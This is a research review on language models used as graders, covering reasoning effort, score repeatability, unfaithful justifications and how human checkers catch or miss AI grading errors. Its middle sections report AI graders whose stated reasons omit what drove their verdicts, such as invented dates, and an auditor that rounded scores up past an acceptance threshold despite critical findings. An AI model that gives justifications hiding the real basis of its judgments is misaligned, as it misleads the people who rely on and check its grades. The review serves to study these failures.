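Some models let users turn trained reasoning on and off, so the same model can be compared with and without it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, testing three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench and showing each pair of answers in both orders. These are the percentages correct for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

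| Condition | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Rubric added | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |
| Reference answer added | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 |
| Long reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Long reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, where the grader has to find a mistake, and the rubric helped very little there. The rubric was better for safety, where the main question is which requests a chatbot should refuse and how, and a model cannot work out the benchmark's refusal policy by reasoning for longer. Jayarao and colleagues did not report results for the rubric and long reasoning together, so it is unclear whether the two gains add up.

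Even with long reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right on only 47% of the difficult chat pairs and 48% of the safety pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Accuracy rose most on mathematics and coding, while on safety and factual knowledge it rose little and sometimes fell. For the largest model, long reasoning raised overall accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% but used more than six times as many tokens. The prompt asked for an explanation before the verdict in both modes, and for a short one in the mode without long reasoning, so the 5.7-point gain is that of long reasoning over a brief explanation.

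The paper's examples show how reasoning can help or hurt. One mathematics question required counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers up to 50, where 49 counts twice. Without long reasoning, the grader chose the more detailed solution, which had counted 49 wrongly. With long reasoning, it worked out the answer itself, got 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the correct solution. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the grader was right without long reasoning, but with it brought in other considerations and chose the wrong answer. When two answers disagreed about whether iron oxide or copper oxide makes Mars red, the grader was right without long reasoning, and adding it made no difference.

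Reasoning only about the difficult cases would cost less, but these models could not identify them. When Zhang and colleagues asked them whether they needed to reason about a pair, they answered yes more than 99% of the time. A separate program trained to make the choice did better. With two Llama-based graders, reasoning about every pair gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.1 times the basic cost, while reasoning about only some pairs gave 80.9% at 2.9 times the cost.

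Reasoning has a weaker record when models grade the quality of language. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with similar models that do not reason at length. On summaries, DeepSeek-R1's scores had an average Kendall's tau of 0.351 with human ratings, against 0.399 for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from. R1 agreed less with the human ratings on coherence, relevance and fluency but much more on consistency (0.565 against 0.331), which requires checking a summary's facts against the article.

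Results from OpenAI's models don't fit the simple rule which that result suggests, that reasoning helps with checking but not with impressions. The reasoning model o3-mini did worse on consistency than GPT-4o-mini (about 0.24 against 0.43) and better on coherence. GPT-4o-mini is only a presumed counterpart and may differ in other ways, so a comparison within one model is more reliable. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its correlation with human ratings of English-to-German translations from 0.471 to 0.577, but left its average on summaries almost unchanged.

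Two other comparisons found no benefit from reasoning. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles for Research* (2025) reports that models scored research quality similarly with and without reasoning, but they saw only titles and abstracts, which may contain too little information to reason about. Yoshida found that the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini agreed less closely than GPT-4o mini with experts' scores for English learners' essays, partly because they marked too generously.

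### More effort on newer models

Many current models reason by default, so the practical choice is often how much reasoning to request. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested the effect of that choice at Khan Academy, an online school. Five models judged 900 short conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics. Each request covered one criterion, for a total of 2,100 verdicts. The table gives the models' agreement with the majority verdict of three trained people, measured by Cohen's kappa.

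| Reasoning effort | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | – | 0.713 | 0.701 | 0.756 | 0.750 |
| Low | 0.794 | 0.710 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.700 |
| Medium | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.743 |
| High | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.742 |

More reasoning effort improved accuracy overall, and the trend was statistically clear, but no single step up in effort was significant. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 0.06, while the two smaller GPT models did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. High effort nearly doubled the cost of GPT-5.4, from $3.22 to $6.12 per thousand verdicts. Every prompt asked for a reason of up to 25 words before the verdict, so even the no-reasoning setting included a little reasoning.

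Reasoning before scoring should help more with proofs, which take effort to check, but the gain depends on how much the model already reasons. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B's agreement on which proofs should pass rose from 0.72 at minimal reasoning effort to 0.84 at the highest setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about 2,400 tokens of reasoning per proof by default. Raising that to 10,400 quadrupled the cost and left agreement at 0.840. Ten of its 200 verdicts changed, five for the better and five for the worse.

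A small rise in average agreement can also be a useful improvement. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) describes a grading model that looked for several kinds of failure in answers to multi-step questions. Between low and high effort, its agreement with human labels rose by only 1.19 percentage points, to 99.07%, but its disagreements fell by more than half, from 2.12% to 0.93%. The benefit is easier to see in the F1 score, which rose from 0.896 to 0.962. F1 combines the share of real failures that the grader finds with the share of its reported failures that are real.

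More reasoning effort also improved agreement when graders were compared with another model instead of a person. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small grader trained on medium-effort reasoning agreed with a stronger model 86% of the time, compared with 80% for one trained on low-effort reasoning.

### Gains in repeatability

Reasoning can make a grader's scores more repeatable without making them more accurate. *Elmes* (2026), which presents a system for building rubrics for educational tasks, includes a test in which models had to reason before grading a chatbot's tutoring. Reasoning made their scores vary less, but it brought the scores closer to those of experts for only some models. The loss of spread that Wang and colleagues measured may partly explain the reduced variation, since a model with nearly all its probability on one score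 will usually give that score again.

Frohn's results show that a more repeatable model can agree less with people. Without long reasoning, GPT-5.4 was the most repeatable of the three GPT models, with a kappa of 0.942 between its own repeated verdicts, but it agreed least with people (0.701). GPT-5.4 Nano was the least repeatable (0.886) but reached 0.750 with people. Taking a majority vote of up to seven verdicts raised no model's agreement with people by more than 0.02, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

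Many people grade with a model's temperature set to zero, which makes it always pick its most probable next token, because the results are easier to reproduce. For a single verdict from GPT-5.4 Nano, this setting lowered agreement with people from 0.750 to 0.564. It had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

A consistent grader should also give the same verdict when two answers swap places. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this with 650 questions and six answers to each. Even the best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, changed their preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Deeper reasoning helped only slightly. Having the model write its own rubric for the question before judging reduced these reversals by 16.1%, perhaps because the model then applied the same criteria to every pair.

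Feng and colleagues found that models with fewer reversals tended to score higher on benchmarks with labelled answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80 on one and 0.89 on another. Consistency is therefore a reasonable guide when choosing between models, but making a model more consistent won't necessarily make it more accurate, since the rubric it writes for itself may be wrong.

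## Tests of whether the stated reasons produced the score

A justification is *plausible* if readers find it convincing and *faithful* if it names the considerations that produced the score. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) treats the two separately and describes a plausible rationale as one that seems believable "regardless of truth". *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained essay scores in much the same terms as human raters. This similarity makes their explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that the models scored the essays for those reasons.

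*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) shows that a model's stated reasons can omit a cause of its verdict. GPT-4o read two answers to a question from a Reddit forum, chose the better one and gave a brief reason. Below the answers, the researchers added invented dates, 2025 for one and 1950 for the other. Over 100 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 times when it was dated 2025 and 42 times when the dates were swapped. At least 30 verdicts therefore depended on the dates, but no justification mentioned them. The justifications praised qualities such as clarity and completeness. A reader could confirm that the chosen answer was clear without learning that the model would have rejected it with a different date.

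### Changing a detail that should not matter

Most tests of faithfulness share this experiment's design. Researchers keep the answers fixed, vary an irrelevant cue, and record whether the verdict changes and whether the justification mentions the cue. If the verdict changes and the justification doesn't mention the cue, the justification has left out something that affected the verdict.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and six kinds of label: the answer's source and date, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives results for the date labels. The shift is how many percentage points more often the model chose the first text when that text had the newer date.

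| Grading model | Forum answers: shift | Forum answers: reasons that mention the date | Stories: shift | Stories: reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth model, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on stories and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen3 often mentioned dates when they judged forum answers but almost never when they judged stories, even though the dates affected their judgments of both.

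Mentioning a cue doesn't make a justification faithful either. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's justifications for forum answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. No model's justifications mentioned gender, and the gender labels had no consistent effect, so leaving gender out was probably appropriate. However, the shift is a net figure, so it would be zero if a label changed ten verdicts in each direction.

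A model is sometimes right to use the date, since a science answer from 1950 may be out of date, but it should still mention the date in its justification. A more serious limitation is that the reply format put the choice before the reason, so these justifications could not have influenced the verdict. The results may not apply to a model that reasons first.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

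In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) examined the problem and tested a remedy. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, with each summary labeled as the work of either a language model or older summarizing software.

| Condition | What the grading model sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The correct labels |
| Flip | The labels the wrong way round |
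| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-after | The wrong labels, then the correct ones |

In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, so neither should have won. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

To measure anchoring in verdicts, Tapwal and colleagues compared each condition with the blind one and calculated how much of the movement went towards the side that the label favoured:

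anchoring = towards the label / (towards the label + away from it + towards a tie)

This share can equal 1 even when very few verdicts move, so they also reported the size of the movement. To measure anchoring in the explanations, they used only the pairs whose verdict stayed the same. They measured how far the wording moved from the blind explanation, and whether the new explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label or of the other label.

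The remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps. The model first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations and no verdict. It then scores each criterion using only those notes. Finally, the scores determine the verdict. The table shows how Mistral 7B judged 1,000 pairs of summaries blind and with the "truth" labels, which attributed the first summary in each pair to a language model.

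| Prompt | First summary preferred, blind | First summary preferred, labels | Ties, blind | Ties, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and explain | 550 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge on the four criteria | 206 | 920 | 710 | 76 |
| Fix the evidence first | 93 | 90 | 824 | 825 |

The labels moved at most 1% of any model's verdicts towards the favoured side when the evidence was fixed first. But a grader that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by the labels. Because the pairs were nearly equal, this test can't show whether a grader using the method can still identify the better of two unequal summaries.

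Listing the criteria without fixing the evidence made all five models more sensitive to the labels than the simple prompt did. This is weak evidence against reasoning first, because the criteria prompt still asked for the verdict before the explanation. It's also unclear what changed the verdicts. Mistral chose the first summary all 1,000 times with the flipped labels and again with the placebo badges, so the presence of any label may have mattered more than its content. Tapwal and colleagues' text and tables are inconsistent about what the flipped labels mean.

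The evidence on explanations is weaker still. The wording changed a great deal even when the verdict did not, but any change to a prompt can alter wording. Mistral's explanations leaned towards the favoured label most often, at about 43%, but a rate below half does not show that the label caused this.

Another of their tests is closer to ordinary grading because the cue was in the text being graded. Adding redundant sentences to one summary moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards that summary under the simple prompt, and at most 2% when the model settled on its evidence before giving a verdict.

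### Showing the model an earlier score

A grading model may see an earlier score when it regrades a revised answer or checks another model's work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether that score influences the new one. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, but the prompt did not disclose that it was random.

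| Grading model | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The fall in scores was statistically clear for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, although for Gemma and the largest Llama it was tiny.

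On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave lower scores when the prompt called the text a revision, even without stating an earlier score. It averaged 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also gave the attempt number and earlier score. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9 on that task, but on a summarization task, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27.

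Reasoning before scoring did not reduce the effect of the added information on GPT-4.1 in the summarization task. The information lowered its score by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt and by 0.63 with a prompt that required an analysis of each criterion first. The drop was larger with the second prompt because the analysis raised the score that GPT-4.1 gave without the added information. With the information, the scores under the two prompts were almost identical, at 3.82 and 3.83. A warning to ignore the earlier score did not reduce the effect either. This was one model on one task, so it doesn't show that reasoning generally makes anchoring worse.

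Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that an older model had put in the wrong compliance category. It corrected 21.6% of them when the old label was hidden and 11.3% when it was shown. A model that checks grades should therefore not be shown the original grade, and the same concern applies to human checkers.

An earlier score can change the reasons too. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 health research papers that experts had scored from 1 to 4. Putting the experts' score in the prompt raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B from 64% to 84%. In a closer study of a smaller Llama model, reviews whose scores rose to the correct level emphasized strengths more and weaknesses less, while those whose scores fell to the correct level emphasized novelty less. The reasons would fit the model's score, even though the experts' score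 had helped to produce both.

The supplied score had only a modest effect on the final score. When Preiss and Yang supplied every score from 1 to 4 in turn, the final score matched the supplied one 32% of the time. A model that ignored the supplied score and always gave a paper the same score would have matched it 25% of the time.

### Correct findings with the wrong score

Sometimes a model's reasons are right but its score doesn't follow from them. *RealMath-Eval* attributes such cases to leniency more than to missed errors. The experts gave points only for the steps the rubric required, while the models also rewarded a plausible approach or a correct final answer.

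In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch by planting faults in research artifacts, which are sets of files that record a project's claims, experiments, code and abandoned approaches. They converted 23 machine-learning papers into artifacts and planted five faults in each. An automated auditor built on Claude then listed the problems it found, rated their severity and scored each artifact from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

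| Planted fault | Artifacts in which the auditor found it |
|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that does not exist | 23 of 23 |
| A claim recommends an approach that the record lists as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A claim goes far beyond its evidence | 23 of 23 |
| A claim no longer states what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment is linked to a claim that does not exist | 5 of 23 |

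The auditor flagged the dead-end fault as critical in 22 of the 23 artifacts. The rubric called for a score of 1 or 2 on the related quality, but the auditor gave 3 or 4 each time. A 3 might be fair as an overall impression of a careful record with one bad claim. In 17 artifacts, the auditor also rounded its average score up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance.

Liu and colleagues propose that the model report only its findings and that software compute the grade from them by a fixed rule. A rule capping the related score at 2 for any critical finding would have put all 22 scores in the prescribed range.

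A rule can't act on a fault that the model misses, such as the 18 misdirected experiments that the auditor overlooked. Liu and colleagues suggest finding those with an ordinary program that checks every link. Under a strict rule, one false critical finding would also lower the grade of a sound artifact. The benchmark doesn't show how often the auditor raises false alarms, because it counted only whether the auditor found the planted faults.

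A rule cannot settle what an ambiguous rubric means either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* describes an essay that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8 because they treated its missing citation differently. All three of the leading models named the missing section of law in their justifications, so the omission was easy to identify, but someone still had to decide how many marks to deduct for it. A fixed rule may also move grades away from human ones, as RAND's formulas for combining criteria usually did.

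*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a less strict test, in which a second model checks whether each explanation supports its score. This could catch a score of 4 that accompanies a critical finding. But GPT-4o's justifications in the date experiment would probably pass, because they cite clarity and completeness, which are good reasons to prefer an answer.

### How well human graders explain their scores

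People may not explain their scores faithfully either. In *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) examined 400 gradings of 100 school essays by ten tutors, who scored ten criteria and marked the passages that supported each score. The researchers built a reconstructed score from these records, then removed parts of each explanation to see how the reconstruction changed.

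Removing an important criterion, such as description or character, lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average. Removing marked passages had very little effect. Talsania and colleagues suggest that tutors may choose these passages to support a judgment they have already made.

Much of this result follows from the formula, which averages the same value over all the marked passages for each criterion, so removing one of several passages can't change the average. Talsania and colleagues also found that the number of passages marked for each criterion explained only 16% of the variation in total scores. But tutors can mark a passage as a strength or a weakness, so a simple count should not predict the score well.

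They describe their evidence as structural, not causal, and it doesn't prove that the tutors' explanations were unfaithful. A fairer comparison with models would be to give tutors the same essays with different irrelevant labels and check whether their comments mention the labels. Until someone runs that test, there is no good reason to assume that human explanations are faithful.

### What a reader can still verify

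A reader can often check whether a justification's statements about the answer are true, such as the claim that a student never mentioned density, even though the reader usually can't tell whether those statements produced the score. If a statement is false, the grade is probably wrong, whether or not the statement produced it. If it is true, the reader can apply the rubric to that fact and see whether the points match. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, someone who read the auditor's findings and ignored its scores would have learned of all 22 critical faults.

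This works less well for evidence that the justification leaves out. In Preiss and Yang's experiment, when the models scored papers too low, their reviews covered more than three quarters of the strengths that experts had noted. When the models scored papers too high, their reviews covered less than a quarter of the weaknesses that experts had noted. A reader may therefore have to look in the answer itself to find out why a grade is too generous.

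## Experiments on people who check automated grades

Experiments can show whether people correct a wrong score when shown one. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, after publicly registering their plan.

### Greek teachers and deliberately wrong scores

Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The right grade was 8 in the harsh version, where the student had four correct answers, and 2 in the lenient version, where the student had one. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the rest read that an AI grading system had. Nobody saw any reasons for the score,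 but teachers could work out the right grade from the list.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 in place was off by three points.

| Wrong score | Average error, colleague's score | Average error, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
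| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh scores, the adjusted difference of 0.30 points is 22% of the error that remained when the score was attributed to a colleague. The adjustment accounts for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and similar characteristics. Without it, the difference is 0.20 points, or 14%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The student work and the score were identical under both labels, so only the supposed source could explain the difference. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

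For lenient scores, the AI label had no clear effect. But the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so the experiment doesn't rule out automation bias among teachers when an AI is too generous. When Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores, which is some evidence that the bias is stronger for harsh ones.

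The errors that had nothing to do with AI were larger. Even when the suggested score came from a colleague and the list had reduced the task to counting, teachers' grades were off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average. Some teachers may have had reasons to depart from the count, such as thinking that one answer mattered more than the others. The suggested 5 may also have pulled their grades towards it, but no group graded the same work without a suggested score, so the size of this effect is unknown. Because every suggested score was wrong, the experiment also can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct one.

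It is also unclear why the AI label mattered. After grading, teachers rated how able, fair and responsible the initial grader seemed, and Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the AI's perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain, but they give a school no reason to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be its best checkers.

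### Measuring whether a justification helps

Two other studies from 2026 tested whether justifications help people recognize errors in answers to questions. They are indirect evidence about checking grades, which requires applying a rubric as well as knowing the subject.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 undergraduates to judge a model's answers to competition mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without justification and eight others with the model's reasoning. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. Each figure is based on 152 judgments, so the difference of about four judgments could easily be due to chance. The experiment found no sign that justifications help, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

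Like percent agreement, overall accuracy can be high for a reader who accepts every answer. If ten of 100 answers are wrong, for example, that reader judges 90% of them correctly. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose a measure called *balanced verifiability*. They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is correct and whether a reader judged it correctly without the justification. They then find how often readers judge each group correctly with the justification, and average the four rates.

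| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Number of answers | Judged correctly with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 80 | 80 (100%) |
| Correct | Rejected | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 0 (0%) |

Without the justifications, the reader is right about 84 answers. With them, the reader is right about 91, which looks like an improvement. But the reader now finds only two of the ten wrong answers instead of four. Balanced verifiability is low:

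(1.00 + 0.90 + 0.50 + 0.00) / 4 = 0.60

A reader who accepted every answer would get 0.50, so the measure suits spot-checks, where most of the grades may be right and the purpose is to find the few that are wrong. But a reader who works through a problem a second time may correct their own mistake without help, so a value above 0.50 doesn't prove that the justification made the difference.

For their larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as the readers, after finding that the models' verdicts agreed moderately well with the students' (kappa of about 0.5). More accurate models tended to give less verifiable justifications on all five sets of questions. Zhu and colleagues also followed one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training. On school mathematics, its justifications helped readers catch 72% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. After the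 developers trained it further on pairs of answers, with one in each pair labelled as better, the share fell to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. If the same is true of grading models, the mistakes that a better grader still makes may be harder to notice.

### When the checker could not have judged alone

The students in the mathematics experiment were good at the task without help, so the justifications helped them little. Models that read the same answers benefited more. Models that had to give a verdict immediately were right 55.0% of the time without the justification and 84.8% with it. When they could reason first, the justification raised their accuracy only from 85.0% to 90.8%. This suggests that a justification helps a checker who could not have judged the answer alone. But the models that answered immediately had no chance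 to do the working themselves, and a person who doesn't understand the mathematics might not gain as much.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Three of the four groups also saw information in addition to these answers. In the table, "recovery" means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

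| What students saw | Correct overall | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations made students more likely to agree with its right answers and to correct its wrong ones. If the explanations had only made students more trusting, students would have corrected fewer wrong answers. Each group had 20 students who saw the same four wrong answers, for a total of 80 chances to correct the AI. Students corrected it 38 times with explanations and 22 times without, so even with explanations they failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. Because there were only four such questions, the result depends heavily on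 how visible the flaws in those four explanations were.

The LSAT experiment had no group without AI help, so it can't show whether students would have struggled alone, which might be why the explanations helped. Cohen and colleagues included such a group in an experiment on visual puzzles, where people work out which shape completes a pattern. People without help solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised this to between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what came with it, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. The group with written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences in recovery were not quite significant.

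For an explanation to help someone who cannot judge alone, that person must therefore be able to check the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easy to compare with a written logic question, whereas people have to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The two experiments also used different models, one of which may simply have written better explanations.

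Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made a similar argument in 2024. As Zhu and colleagues summarize it, explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together, because they seldom help the person verify that the answer is correct. Zhu and colleagues' attempts to improve justifications fit this argument. Model readers found justifications more verifiable when they included new information, such as a comparison with other solutions to the same problem or the results of an outside fact-check, but not when they were only reworded or given a statement of confidence.

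The argument also applies to grades. A checker can quickly confirm that a student never mentioned density, but has to grade the answer again to judge whether it "shows limited understanding".

### Linking each judgment to a passage

Showing the passage a judgment is based on can make the judgment easier to verify. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested FeedbackWriter, a system that does this, in an introductory economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each criterion in the rubric, GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences in the essay, judged whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. The teaching assistants saw the sentences highlighted and could reverse any judgment with one click.

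The assistants changed 11.3% of the AI's judgments, but that figure doesn't show how many errors they missed. In a separate check of 60 essays, an expert disagreed with 15.4% of the same system's judgments. If the expert was right and these essays were typical, the assistants left at least a quarter of the errors uncorrected, even if every change they made was correct. However, some of the expert's disagreements may have been reasonable differences of opinion.

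The assistants said the highlights helped them find the evidence for a judgment. When the AI's judgment differed from theirs, they read the text around the highlights to understand why. They also said the AI tended to be too strict, which they preferred. Readers can easily check a complaint that a student has missed something, but they have less reason to look for a problem when a criterion is marked as met.

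Students who received feedback through FeedbackWriter made better revisions, as scored by GPT-4o. The comparison group's assistants had no AI suggestions, so the trial tested the whole system and can't isolate the effect of the highlights. The assistants' scores were also more consistent with one another when they used FeedbackWriter, perhaps because they applied the rubric more carefully or because they all followed the same suggestions. Reviewing the AI's work took them about as long as grading without it.

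### Confidence labels and longer explanations

In *Smarter Together*, Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026) looked more directly at whether teachers change the right marks. Their system, TC-MAG, marks primary-school mathematics in several language-model steps and labels each mark as high or low confidence. Fourteen teachers in Singapore worked through 32 student answers under time pressure. They could mark each answer themselves or look at the AI's mark. Half of the answers came with a step-by-step explanation, which included the marking guideline and rubric, and half with a short summary. The table covers the cases where teachers looked at the AI's mark.

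| Explanation | Confidence label | Wrong marks that teachers changed | Correct marks that teachers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | High | 57% | 5% |
| Step by step | Low | 62% | 14% |
| Summary | High | 64% | 13% |
| Summary | Low | 69% | 36% |

With step-by-step explanations, teachers wrongly changed fewer correct marks but also caught fewer wrong ones. These explanations were more persuasive than summaries, and some teachers checked less as a result. In interviews, some said that seeing the right rubric and guideline made them think the mark must be right. With a summary, they were unsure why the AI had given a mark, so they went back to the student's work.

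Which format is better depends on how common errors are. Suppose teachers review 1,000 high-confidence marks, of which 100 are wrong, and correct every error they notice. With step-by-step explanations, they would correct 57 wrong marks and spoil 45 right ones, leaving 88 errors. With summaries, they would correct 64 and spoil 117, leaving 153 errors, more than if nobody had checked. If half of the marks were wrong, the two formats would leave almost the same number of errors, 240 and 245. These figures are only illustrative, because teachers might change fewer marks if they knew that errors were rare.

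The rates are also imprecise. If the questions were evenly balanced, each rate is based on at most 56 decisions, so the difference between 57% and 64% could easily be chance. The difference in how often teachers changed correct low-confidence marks, 14% versus 36%, is large enough to take more seriously. The company that makes the system funded the study and employed the teachers.

The confidence label strongly affected whether teachers accepted a mark. With step-by-step explanations, they accepted 84% of marks labelled high-confidence and 48% of those labelled low-confidence. Relying on the label helps only if it is accurate, and teachers missed 43% of the wrong marks that had a high-confidence label and a step-by-step explanation. In the LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and showing students those probabilities did not raise their overall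 accuracy. Confidence labels can help checkers notice errors labelled low-confidence, but they make errors labelled high-confidence look safer.

### Comparing one student's work with another's

A checker can also look for wrong grades by comparing similar pieces of work. In *CoGrader*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which an instructor chooses a strong and a weak report as benchmarks. A language model then regrades the other reports against these two, and charts show how each report compares with them on every criterion. This could help a checker notice when the model has given similar reports different scores, which is hard to see when checking one report at a time.

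Twelve instructors and teaching assistants used CoGrader to grade five student projects. On criteria that needed human judgment, they changed or rejected 64% of the AI's scores and comments on average, so they did not simply accept its output. But this figure doesn't measure how many wrong scores they corrected, because it combines scores with comments, and an instructor might rewrite a comment only to improve its tone.

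The participants' final ranking of the projects was close to the original one from the course, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. They agreed less about individual grades. One project that had originally received a B− got grades from C to A−. The participants liked the comparisons, but nobody graded without them, so it's unclear whether the charts improved accuracy. Comparisons also have the same weakness as every other check against the model's own output, because a grade that matches the instructor's benchmark will look right even if the benchmark's score is wrong.

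### Less effort when the AI is confident

Checkers may also put in less effort when they see the AI's judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this in an online fact-checking experiment. They paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false, with a link to a web search and GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements with an estimate of 80% were true.

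People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. Some of this difference may be because the statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people. Spending less time can also be sensible when good evidence is already available. In a spot-check, though, it means that people give the least attention to confident errors, which a confidence label will not reveal.

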